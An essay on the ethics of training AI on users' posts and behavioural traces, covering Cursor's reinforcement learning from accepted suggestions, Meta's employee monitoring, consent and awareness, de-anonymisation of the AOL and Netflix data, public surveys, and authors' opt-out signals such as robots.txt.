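Coding assistants learn from how programmers respond to their suggestions. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and lets her accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's actions more or less likely according to the scores they earn. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. The average score for showing a suggestion that has probability p of being accepted is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model learns to show only suggestions with more than a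 25% chance of acceptance.

The method requires users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting responses to them. In September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and each round of release and collection took one and a half to two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

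Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from user interactions, and a new version is released as often as every five hours. The team judged the results partly by how often users kept an edit and how often they sent a dissatisfied reply. A programmer produces this information without rating anything, and she can't avoid doing so by ignoring a suggestion, because that also counts as a response.

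Employers can record much more than this. In April 2026, Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted AI agents that could operate a computer, but its models still had trouble with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A developer can pair what was on a screen with what the person did next and train a model to predict the action, just as a recommender predicts a click. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) notes that Meta has not said whether it did this with the recordings.

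### The argument from unawareness

The argument against training on such data starts from the premise that consent requires awareness, because nobody can agree to something they know nothing about. People are unaware of the behavioural traces they leave. Since training on someone's personal data without consent wrongs that person, training on these traces wrongs the people who left them.

The claim that consent requires awareness is the most secure part of the argument. Simmons included it in his conditions for tacit consent. Edward's daydreaming board member is a possible exception, but he was to blame for missing the chairman's question, while a Pinterest user who lingers over a picture of a compost bin has not missed any question.

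It is less clear whether people are unaware of their traces, because they may know that a service records their activity without knowing who receives the data or that it trains AI. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes the monitoring of every click, tap and scroll as a long-standing part of the bargain of using Facebook and Instagram. People who have watched a feed adapt to their interests must have some idea that the service records what they do, but they may not know that their history also trains a model that ranks pictures for everyone else.

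Workers can similarly know that their employer is monitoring them without knowing who else has the results. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports on an investigation by three American universities into common workplace monitoring programs. Some of the programs had shared workers' names, e-mail addresses and other details with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. The investigation was not about AI training.

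This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument to treat traces more strictly than posts. If the objection is that people didn't know about the training, it applies to training on old blog posts too. An objection based on people not knowing they were being recorded does single out traces, but it doesn't cover people who knew. Meta's employees knew because the company had told them in a memo, and an opponent of such training would hardly want to allow it in their case.

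### What a notice can and cannot do

Companies usually reply that they do tell people. They show a cookie banner on their website and explain in a privacy policy that they collect information about how people use the service in order to improve it. Anyone who continues has had formal notice, but that is only an opportunity to become aware, and few people take it. A visitor who clicks "accept" to reach a recipe has usually learnt nothing about what the company collects or why.

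Reading the policy may not help much either, because a phrase such as "to personalise your experience" could cover a list of recently viewed pages or a model with 20 billion parameters. The timing of notice is another difficulty. Pinterest trained on two years of past activity, and if a company announces such a project only when training starts, users have no say over the use of their earlier activity unless they can also withdraw the old records.

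Companies can give users better notice, as GitHub did in March 2026. GitHub, which hosts software projects and offers a coding assistant called Copilot, announced that it would begin training on individual users' interactions unless they opted out. It listed what it might use, including the suggestions users accepted or changed, the code around their cursor, their file names and how they moved between files. Users who had already opted out of an earlier form of collection did not have to do so again, and those who opted out would keep all of Copilot's features. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, gave 24 April as the starting date, so users had about a month to decide.

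For a programmer who read the announcement, this comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions. She knew what GitHub was asking and how long she had to refuse, and refusing took a few clicks. But if a programmer never saw the announcement, her silence isn't evidence of what she wanted. GitHub wrote "Should you decide to participate in this program", although anyone who made no decision would participate. Asking programmers to opt in would have avoided the problem, but fewer would have participated.

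GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. When a programmer uses Copilot inside a private repository, however, Copilot has to process some of the code, and GitHub may train on the code Copilot processes unless she has opted out. GitHub explained this openly in its notice, but even a careful reader could remember only that private code was excluded and misunderstand what may happen to the code she is working on.

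### Justifications other than consent

The argument's remaining claim, that training on personal data without consent wrongs the person, is too strong as a general rule. Banks and payment companies train models on customers' transactions to detect fraud. A thief using a stolen card will not agree to have his purchases analysed, and a system that left out everyone who had not agreed would protect fewer people. Most cardholders would have little reason to complain if the bank used their records only to detect fraud. European data protection law allows personal data to be processed on several grounds other than consent, including legitimate interests, and the moral case for allowing some of them doesn't depend on the law.

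A company relying on its own interests has more to prove, and should at least be able to say why it needs this data from these people. Cursor has a fair partial answer, since its method works only with responses to the latest model and, with Composer, needs large batches because the signal is noisy. This shows that it needs many users, but not that it needs all of them. GitHub had already improved Copilot with data from Microsoft employees before it turned to its customers, which suggests that a smaller group can be enough for some purposes. GitHub says a wider range of programmers would help with a wider range of work. That is plausible, but a company could also look for that variety among volunteers.

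The defence that training is impersonal is weaker for a recommender than for a language model, because a recommender uses what it has learnt from everyone, together with each user's history, to select what she sees. She may benefit, as the gardener who finds a useful greenhouse does, but the same method can keep her scrolling when she would rather stop. If she doesn't know what the system is learning from, she cannot easily correct it or work around it, so her ignorance matters even to someone who thinks consent was unnecessary.

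Another defence is that a trace may expose a person less than a post would. One click among billions reveals much less than a passage about the author's own life, and the trained recommender may keep hardly any record of who clicked. For example, nearly all of PinFM's parameters are in a table that describes pictures. The model stores no entries for individual users and instead takes a user's history as input each time it ranks pictures for her.

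Brüel Gabrielsson's results give this defence some support. In those experiments, one part of the model represents products and another processes shoppers' histories. Training repeats a popular product hundreds or thousands of times but almost never repeats the same stretch of one shopper's history, so the part that represents products is far more likely to memorise its training data. Chen and colleagues, on the other hand, trained on their data about three times, and their tests measured saves and hides rather than whether anyone could extract a user's history. The defence is reasonable for these models but still needs testing.

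The case for training on passively collected data is weaker for coding assistants, because the model learns from more than the programmer's response. Her acceptance of a suggestion is a single number, which is useful only together with the suggestion and the code that led to it. Training makes that suggestion more likely in similar code. If the original code contains a password or a customer's name, that code could expose more than many blog posts do. A keystroke log may be worse, since it can include sentences that a person typed and then deleted because she had decided not to share them.

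### Whether removing names is enough

Companies often say they train only on anonymous records. If that is true, the argument from unawareness does not apply, since it concerns personal data. Two data releases from 2006 show how hard it is to make behavioural records anonymous.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 of its users had made over three months. The data was intended for researchers, and AOL had replaced each user's name with a number. Within days, reporters from *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people who shared her surname. Her searches identified her only when read together, which was possible because AOL had kept them all under the same number.

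The log was also misleading. It contained searches about hand tremors and bipolar disorder, but she told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. A stranger could easily have taken the log for an accurate picture of her, as Anér had feared.

In October 2006, Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but without names, for a contest that offered a million dollars for improving its film recommendations. Netflix assured subscribers that they probably could not reliably find even their own records, because it had published less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, calculated that the release covered almost an eighth of subscribers and found little sign of alteration.

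Narayanan and Shmatikov then asked how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find her record. Their program starts with a few films she has rated and the approximate ratings and dates. It scores every record in the dataset against this information, giving more weight to films that fewer subscribers rated. Each film's weight is 1 ÷ log n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the best match only if its score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports that the subscriber is not in the data. To test this safeguard, they removed the target's record and ran the search again, and the program usually correctly reported that she was not in the data.

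Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days, were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker needed only about three more bits of information, roughly the answers to three yes-or-no questions, which a colleague could learn by chatting about films. Someone who started with nothing would need 19 bits.

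Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with the Internet Movie Database, where people post ratings publicly. They identified the Netflix records of some known users and found apparent political preferences in them. Those users had deliberately published a few opinions about films, which linked them to a much longer list of ratings they had given only to Netflix. An active footprint can thus identify the person behind data that they never made public. The damage is hard to undo, because anyone with the dataset may be able to recognise such a subscriber if she later opens an account under a false name and mentions films from the list.

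Subscribers entered their Netflix ratings on purpose, so the ratings were not behavioural traces in the strict sense. But the method depends only on each person's record being different from everyone else's, and later research found similarly distinctive records in data that people had produced without trying. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of mobile phone locations for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. This measures how distinctive the records are. An attacker would still have to learn the four points and connect them to a name.

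Recommender data is hard to anonymise because recommenders need the features that make a record distinctive. A model can learn which actions usually follow others only if the company keeps each person's actions together and in order. Blurring the dates by a few days would not have stopped Narayanan and Shmatikov's program, and they argue that heavier distortion would make such data useless for predicting preferences. The "anonymized" shopping data in Brüel Gabrielsson's experiments has many actions that occur only once or twice in training, and rare items were the most helpful for finding people in the Netflix data. The accept-or-reject signal from a coding assistant is easier to protect because a company can separate each response from the programmer's other work, though it would still have to deal with the code itself.

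A company that trains on its own records does not publish them, however, and the AOL and Netflix cases would have been much less serious if the data had stayed inside the companies. The cases show that records without names can remain personal data, which makes the argument from unawareness relevant again, but not that a model trained on such records would reveal anyone. Differential privacy, a mathematical approach that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses that risk by limiting how much any one person's data can change the result and adding random noise to hide the remaining influence. It generally reduces accuracy somewhat, especially for rare items.

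Data collected for training can also be exposed before it is used. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in May 2026 that no humans were reviewing the data from their computers and that "Content is sort of stripped out as much as is possible", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that by 23 June Meta had paused the programme because it had left sensitive data exposed. According to Business Standard, an engineer had found that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. The exposure came from storing the recordings, and it would have happened even if Meta had never trained a model on them.

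### Being told without being able to refuse

Meta's programme also shows that people can know about collection without consenting to it. Meta announced the programme, described what the software would capture and gave the reason. But its head of technology, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that there was "no option to opt out" on their work laptops, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Simmons's board members consented by staying silent because they could have spoken up and changed the outcome. By contrast, an employee who keeps working after such an announcement shows only that she wants to keep her job. Reuters reported that Meta was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce from 20 May, which would have made refusing to work under the software seem especially risky.

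Telling people was still better than recording them secretly. Because staff knew about the software, they could avoid opening a bank statement on a work computer, and they could organise. After more than 1,500 of them signed a petition, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption, and the petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that the United States has no federal limit on monitoring workers and that state laws require at most that employers inform them.

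Meta could argue that it did not need consent. An employer may tell its staff which software to use and keep the documents they write without a separate agreement each time. It owns the computers and pays staff for what they do on them. This is a serious argument for recording how someone uses a dropdown menu in a work program, but it is less convincing for the passwords, immigration documents and card details that employees feared the software would capture. It also depends on the recordings being part of the job they accepted. Someone who agreed to write software for a salary has not obviously agreed to help train their own replacement. Some employees feared they were doing that, and Bosworth wrote that Meta was working towards agents that "primarily do the work".

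The ability to refuse seems to have depended more on bargaining power than on the kind of data. GitHub excluded its business customers from training and let individual users opt out, while Meta at first neither excluded its employees nor let them opt out. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that those with the least power in the labour market tend to be the testing grounds for intrusive data collection. Meta's engineers are well paid and hard to replace compared with warehouse staff, but they still needed a petition to win a 30-minute pause.

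As of September 2026 the programme remained suspended, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. Employees could then consent, provided their managers did not hold a refusal against them. Their consent would not cover other people whose words appear on their screens. If a colleague who had declined sent a message to one who had agreed, that message could still be recorded.

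## What people know and expect about the use of their data

Meta told its employees in a memo that their computers would record them. Most people get no such notice, so researchers have surveyed them about what they know about AI training and what they would accept. Researchers have asked much more often about the posts people write than about the traces they leave passively.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared the public's views with those of practitioners, meaning academics and industry staff who work on AI. Respondents answered in 2025, and the paper appeared in November 2026. They were asked whether AI companies should be free to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Of 212 members of the public, 4% were in favour and 90% against, compared with 31% and 64% of 76 practitioners.

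Loakman and Lin present these figures as views on using copyrighted material without consent, but their question did not mention copyright. Respondents may have been thinking of a film studio's trailer or of their own holiday photos. The answers are therefore better evidence of views on active footprints in general than of views on copyright, and they don't cover behavioural traces.

The two groups are also closer than the figures of 31% and 4% make them look. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), practitioners averaged 2.21 and the public 1.39. The paper's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen practitioner would give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen member of the public about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may be more favourable because they find it burdensome to seek permission and because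 faster research helps their careers, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Respondents were recruited through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe. Only 10% of the public sample took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% in a much larger American survey by Pew. The respondents may therefore have been unusually wary of AI, though that alone is unlikely to explain a 90% majority.

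A differently worded question can make the public look much more willing. In *Most Internet Users Have Been Fooled by AI-Generated Content Online*, a survey by the consumer website All About Cookies, 72% of respondents would let social media platforms train AI on users' content if certain conditions were met. The most popular condition, which 45% supported, was that users opt in or give explicit permission. A quarter would never allow it. Someone who wants an opt-in rule could consistently say yes to this question and no to Loakman and Lin's.

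### Who knows about the training

In 2025 Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts. The privacy campaign group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 73% had heard of the plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered Meta's notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered its email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60.

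Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. noyb was considering legal action against Meta, so it had an interest in a low figure. The question also leaves out people who don't want the training but wouldn't much mind it, who may be a large group.

Fewer people seem to know about training on chatbot conversations. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026), a survey of American adults from June 2026, 53% did not know or were unsure that companies use conversations for AI training, and 58% said they were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and the trade site PPC Land notes that the discomfort question followed a description of how most AI services handle conversations. The 58% therefore reflects how people reacted to learning about the practice rather than a worry they already had.

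The evidence on behavioural traces is older and concerns recording rather than training. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, by Kim, Barasz and John, cites research from 2015 in which fewer than 20% of consumers realised that an ordinary web browser shared their communication history, IP address and browsing history. The others mistakenly thought that companies collected only what people explicitly told them. People who don't know that a record exists can't know that it trains a model, so presumably even fewer were aware of training on traces. That awareness may have risen since, and comparing it directly with awareness of training on posts would require asking the same people about both.

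Some people learn that their data is being used to train AI long after the training began. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harms from AI, includes a comment from a person who had only just heard of a deal under which two years of comments and posts had been used for training. People who post complaints are not representative of all users, so their comments cannot show how common this is.

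### What Twitter users thought of researchers

Academic research raised similar questions before chatbots did. In July 2016, 268 people who mainly used public Twitter accounts answered an online survey about researchers who study tweets. About 61% did not know researchers did this, and 65% thought researchers should not use tweets without permission. Yet only 29% said they would opt out of all such research if they could, and 53% would agree if a researcher asked to use one of their tweets. Therefore, at least 18% thought researchers should ask permission and would have given it for one of their tweets.

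Respondents' answers depended on the details of the research. About 47% would be uncomfortable if a researcher analysed their tweet with only a few dozen others, compared with 21% if it was one of millions. About 37% would be uncomfortable if a person read it, and 17% if only a program did. These answers give some support to the defence that AI training is impersonal. But 49% would be uncomfortable with a study of their whole Twitter history, which is closer to what a scraper or a platform collects. The survey also asked about academic researchers, and people may be less generous towards a company building a product.

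### Posts and traces side by side

Surveys often ask how sensitive a kind of data is without mentioning who will use it or why. *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) supplied these details in short scenarios called vignettes. Each respondent judges many vignettes whose features vary independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of one feature while accounting for the others. According to an abstract on the legal research site beSpacific, the study retested two influential measurements, Pew's ratings of sensitive information and Alan Westin's division of the public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. It found that the context of a data use mattered more than a person's general attitude to privacy, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict.

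*When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?* (Vitak, Liao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing posts and traces. In May 2019, 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people gave about 25,000 ratings of vignettes that each specified who was using the data, the kind and amount of data, what the user inferred from it and for what purpose. The table shows how each kind of data changed respondents' concern, relative to web browsing and search history.

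| Data used | Kind of footprint | Americans | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | Active, for chosen readers | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Phone call logs | Behavioural trace | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Text-based posts and messages | Active | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Browsing and search history | Behavioural trace | Baseline | Baseline |
| Photo and video posts | Active | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Phone location | Behavioural trace | −0.05 | +0.02 |
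| Social media posts | Active | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Physical activity, from phone data | Behavioural trace | −0.16 | +0.02 |

Among Americans, only e-mails, social media posts and physical activity differed clearly from the baseline in how much concern they caused. E-mails, which people write on purpose, caused the most concern, and physical activity, which a phone records automatically, caused the least. The kind of data had no statistically significant effect on Dutch respondents' concern. Purpose affected Americans' concern more than the kind of data did, with standardised effects ranging from −0.29 (less concern) for improving traffic to +0.19 (more concern) for creating a national database of citizens. Training AI was not among the purposes.

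In a later experiment, Tran, Lu and colleagues (*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2025) showed each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes about someone receiving their conversations. The vignettes covered eight purposes, including training future AI models. On average, respondents rated the appropriateness of the uses at 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training scored 0.38 points lower than improving people's experience with AI. That difference is too small to separate from chance, though the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two.

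Awareness had a clearer effect. Respondents rated a use 4.15 points lower when they had not been told about the collection than when they had been asked for consent in advance. When they had been told but not asked for consent, the rating was only 0.37 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. In this experiment, people minded not being told more than not having a choice. Even with advance consent, though, respondents generally thought that sharing their conversations was inappropriate.

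Tran and colleagues also asked what data people would let a chatbot see in exchange for more personalized answers. On the same scale, willingness averaged 34.9 for search history and 16.6 for e-mail. Respondents were more protective of messages they had written deliberately than of records a search engine had kept. They rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than social media posts and about as sensitive as browsing history. The intended audience seems to explain these answers better than whether the footprint was active, since people write both e-mails and posts deliberately but choose who receives an e-mail.

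Research on advertising also supports this distinction. Kim and colleagues found that people consider it more acceptable for an advertiser to use information they have stated than information it has inferred about them. The Intercept (2018) reports that people who learnt that an advert relied on inferences were 17% less interested in buying than people who learnt that it relied on information they had provided, or who learnt nothing. People also objected more to the use of information from outside the website showing the advert, and those who learnt that they had been tracked across websites were about 24% less likely to be interested in buying or in visiting the advertiser. If this objection carries over to AI, it applies to scraping posts too, because a scraper takes them away from the site where people wrote them.

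No experiment appears to have asked the same people to judge both posts and behavioural traces as training data. Such an experiment would need to keep the information constant. For example, its vignettes could describe a developer learning of a pregnancy from a public post, a friends-only post or a shopping log. They would separately vary whether the person knew about the recording, whether they knew about the training, whether they could refuse, and whether the model wrote text or recommended products. If people still objected more to the shopping log when these features were the same, the distinction between active and passive footprints would itself matter to them. If not, the distinction would be a proxy for awareness and audience.

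The experiment should measure more than one kind of approval. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to rate six ways of personalising AI, from stated preferences to a camera that tracks facial expressions, separately for usefulness, control and comfort. Participants found the use of psychological characteristics helpful but were uncomfortable with it, a difference that a single question about acceptability might have hidden. Researchers could then offer the experiment's participants a real choice about their own posts and browsing logs, with the default assigned at random, and compare their choices with their earlier answers.

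### Whether behaviour contradicts the surveys

Sceptics about such surveys point out that people express concern and then hand over their data, an argument that Martin and Nissenbaum note is common among opponents of stricter privacy rules. Tran and colleagues' findings seem to support this. On average, their respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

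Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash shows that the answer is worth some risk to them, but that doesn't tell us much about whether they would also agree to AI training on their data, particularly if they didn't know about it. A better test would be how many people refuse when refusing is easy. Surfshark's *AI training on social media* (2026), a review of ten large platforms by a company that sells privacy software, found that opting out usually takes more than pressing one button. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, one commenter complained that a platform demanded screenshots showing that its models held the person's information before it would consider an objection. A low opt-out rate under such conditions is weak evidence of agreement. Defaults also make opt-out rates harder to interpret, a problem that *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines.

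Interviews suggest that people who object to AI training on their data may keep posting because, for many of them, the only way to refuse is to leave the platform. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from training if they had enough information and a chance to refuse. One interviewee had realised that her public research blogs were now training data but felt she had no say in it. Another insisted that nobody should treat her continued contributions as consent.

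### Expectations that a company can change

Even a perfect survey could not settle whether people's expectations should decide what developers may do. European law gives some weight to what people can reasonably expect, and noyb commissioned its survey to dispute Meta's reliance on such expectations. But a company that announces a practice can later cite people's expectation of it as a reason to continue. Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of established norms faces the same difficulty.

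*Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (Rader, 2023) reports an online experiment with 746 participants on technologies that can infer things people might not want to disclose. Participants' beliefs about what other people do and think influenced whether they chose to use such technologies. An announcement that makes AI training look normal could therefore change people's behaviour without giving them a better reason to accept it.

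One reply is to separate what people predict from what they approve of. The German figures show that the two can differ widely, since 73% had heard of Meta's plan and 7% wanted it. A rule based on approval would be harder to manipulate than one based on prediction, but people's objections can also weaken. In both countries that Vitak and colleagues studied, people who believed that privacy no longer exists were less concerned about the data uses they rated. The study does not show which came first, but if a company convinced users that resistance was pointless, they might object less.

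Another reply is to judge each post by what its author could have expected when writing it, so that a new announcement could not change the terms for old material. The Hamburg data protection authority (2025) explains that Meta's announcement covered past public posts, comments and photos as well as new ones, and that a later objection cannot remove the influence of data that has already trained a model. Someone who posted in 2012 and first heard of the plan after training began could protect that post only from future training.

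A rule based only on what people expected when they posted would also exclude some new uses they would welcome. People who put up web pages before search engines existed could not have expected to be listed in one, and many were glad of the visitors. A more flexible rule would count new expectations only if people had a fair chance to refuse while those expectations were forming. Under that rule, an announcement with an easy and lasting way to opt out could gradually change what a company may do with new posts. The company would gain no new permission from an announcement that people missed or could do nothing about, even if they learnt to put up with the new use.

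## Why authors may have stronger claims over posts than over traces

A post is something its author made, as well as information about that person. Someone arguing from authorship can therefore conclude that developers need more permission to train on posts than on behavioural traces such as clicks. In privacy arguments, both count only as information about a person, and traces usually get more protection because the person never meant to share them.

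Suppose a retired plant scientist answers the gardener's question with an illustrated guide to split tomatoes on her own website. The guide took her a weekend and draws on thirty years of work, and the advertisements beside it bring in a little money. A chatbot trained on it and thousands of similar pages can answer the same question, so fewer people need to visit her site. A search engine has a log of what she looked up while writing. Nobody composed the log, she could hardly sell it, and training a model on it would not reduce her readership. According to the authorship argument, a developer should ask her before training on the guide, but the log raises at most a privacy concern.

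Copyright makes a similar distinction. As *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) explains, it protects original work as soon as someone writes it down or otherwise fixes it, but does not protect ideas or facts. The plant scientist can therefore claim copyright in her sentences and drawings, but not in the fact that tomatoes split when heavy rain follows a dry spell. Because a model retains mostly facts and general patterns, she also has to argue, on moral grounds that go beyond copyright, that a company should ask her before profiting from her work in finding and explaining those facts.

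### Whether models compete with authors

The evidence that training takes readers away from authors is mixed. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared the largest websites in C4, a widely used text corpus, with what people asked ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from those websites, but fewer than 1% of the conversations seemed to concern news. In over 30%, users asked for creative writing such as stories and poems, which the websites contained little of. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and came through a service on a technical website, so the users may not have been typical even then.

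Chatbots now routinely look up web pages when they answer, so they compete more directly with the publishers of those pages. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered a Hungarian publisher's complaint against Google in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). Publishers fear that readers will accept a chatbot's summary instead of opening the article. This could happen even if the article was left out of training, so authors worried about losing readers need a say over retrieval as well.

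### What a single post is worth

Any one post contributes almost nothing to a model. If a platform licensed ten billion posts for $100 million a year, each post would earn one cent a year. A member who had written 500 of them would be due five dollars, and processing the payment might cost more than that.

But the same is true of every other member, and the developer would have no corpus without their posts. If the developer paid each author only for the difference her own posts made, it would pay almost nothing for a collection worth $100 million. The small value of one post is a better reason to deal with authors as a group than to ignore them. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a European Commission consultation, proposes a levy to fund open information in general, without giving individual authors a right to payment. Some posts are worth far more than others. The plant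 scientist's guide may be one of a few good sources on its subject, while millions of people have posted "thanks, that worked".

Traces may involve work too, which is a harder problem for the authorship argument. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) propose treating user data at least partly as labour. They argue that treating it as free neglects users' part in creating it, reduces their incentives and distributes the gains unequally. They suggest that competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" could counterbalance the dominant companies. Lanier and Weyl, two of the five authors, suggest that such work could provide income and meaning if many traditional occupations disappear.

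If all user data is labour, a click supports the same kind of claim as a post, though usually a smaller one. Some traces record skill. When an experienced programmer rejects a faulty suggestion from Cursor, she passes on judgment that took years to acquire. Meta wanted its employees' keystrokes because they showed how people get things done on a computer. A model trained on those recordings might compete with the employees more directly than a chatbot competes with the author of a gardening guide.

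But not every trace can plausibly be called labour. Someone who lingers on an advert because the phone rang has done no work, and paying for clicks would encourage people to fake them. Labour also supports a different claim from authorship. A worker can claim wages without the right to decide what happens to the product, whereas an author can normally decide whether anyone may copy her work. So the programmer might deserve a share of what Cursor earns from her rejections without having the right to forbid their use.

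Many authors don't want payment. People answer questions on forums to be helpful or to show what they know, and a campaigner may hope that every chatbot will repeat her arguments. In the 2016 survey of Twitter users, over half said they would let a researcher use one of their tweets if asked. But someone who gladly answers a gardener's question for free may resent a company that charges for her answer. For such people, the authorship argument supports a right to be asked, which a rule offering only money would not give them.

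### When authorship and privacy conflict

A patient's list of medicines is private but takes no skill to write, while the plant scientist's guide took a lot of skill and reveals little about her. People with a privacy interest usually want fewer others to see the information, or want their names removed from it. An author may instead want as many readers as possible and her name on every copy.

Privacy and authorship can conflict over a single photograph. The file's metadata may name the photographer as the owner and record where she took the picture. Deleting the metadata protects her privacy, since the coordinates may lead to her home, but it may also remove the only place where she claims the work. Lee and colleagues looked for copyright notices in part of the CommonPool image collection and found 1.22 million samples with some sign of one. The metadata of 1.09 million of them contained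 a copyright entry, so a developer who deleted all metadata would erase most of these claims. Deleting only the coordinates would preserve the claims, but the copyright entry may itself contain the photographer's name.

### Who can refuse for the author

If authors have a right to be asked, someone has to be able to answer for them, and on the web that is usually the site's operator. Operators name each crawler in robots.txt, so one who objects to OpenAI's training crawler writes a rule for "GPTBot". Operators write terms of service in ordinary language, so they can make finer distinctions there, such as allowing search engines and academic research but forbidding commercial training. The terms may also bind visitors as a contract, but most crawlers ignore them. Authors can attach a copyright notice themselves. It indicates that someone owns the work but usually doesn't mention training,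 and the work is protected even without it.

European copyright law gives some refusals legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends) if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders can withdraw this permission by expressly reserving their works, in machine-readable form if the works are online. According to *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from a technology-industry lobby group, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and obey these reservations. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to following robots.txt.

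The Court of Justice has not settled how this exception applies to training. Szpunar discussed the question at length but advised the Court not to address it, because nothing suggested that the Hungarian publisher's articles had been used to train Google's models. He also warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

In *The Battle for Data*, a study funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the European opt-out as a workable compromise, since no rule can give authors and developers everything they want. Biga argues that an opt-in rule would require developers to license every item, and that copyright still applies to what a trained model produces. The case for an opt-out is reasonable for a newspaper that has lawyers and controls its own website. It is weaker for someone who posts on a forum, because she usually holds the right to opt her posts out of training,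 but the forum controls the robots.txt file. Lee and colleagues recommend an opt-in approach, partly because many owners do not know that scraping and training are happening.

### What two audits found

Longpre and colleagues examined how operators used these signals on 14,000 web domains from the text corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined nearly 4,000 of the largest domains with 10,000 chosen at random. The researchers collected archived copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

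Text counted as restricted by robots.txt if its website completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive. The restricted share of text in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Far more sites restricted use through their terms of service, and about 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use.

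Sites' terms and robots.txt files often disagreed. Many sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, and others had a restrictive file but no terms. Operators also struggled to keep their lists of crawlers complete. Among C4's largest sources, they barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text but Meta's from only 4.1%, and it is unlikely that so many operators deliberately chose to allow Meta's. About 4.5% of sites barred crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, but not the one it actually used. A missing rule is therefore poor evidence of permission, and Longpre and colleagues declined to treat it as consent.

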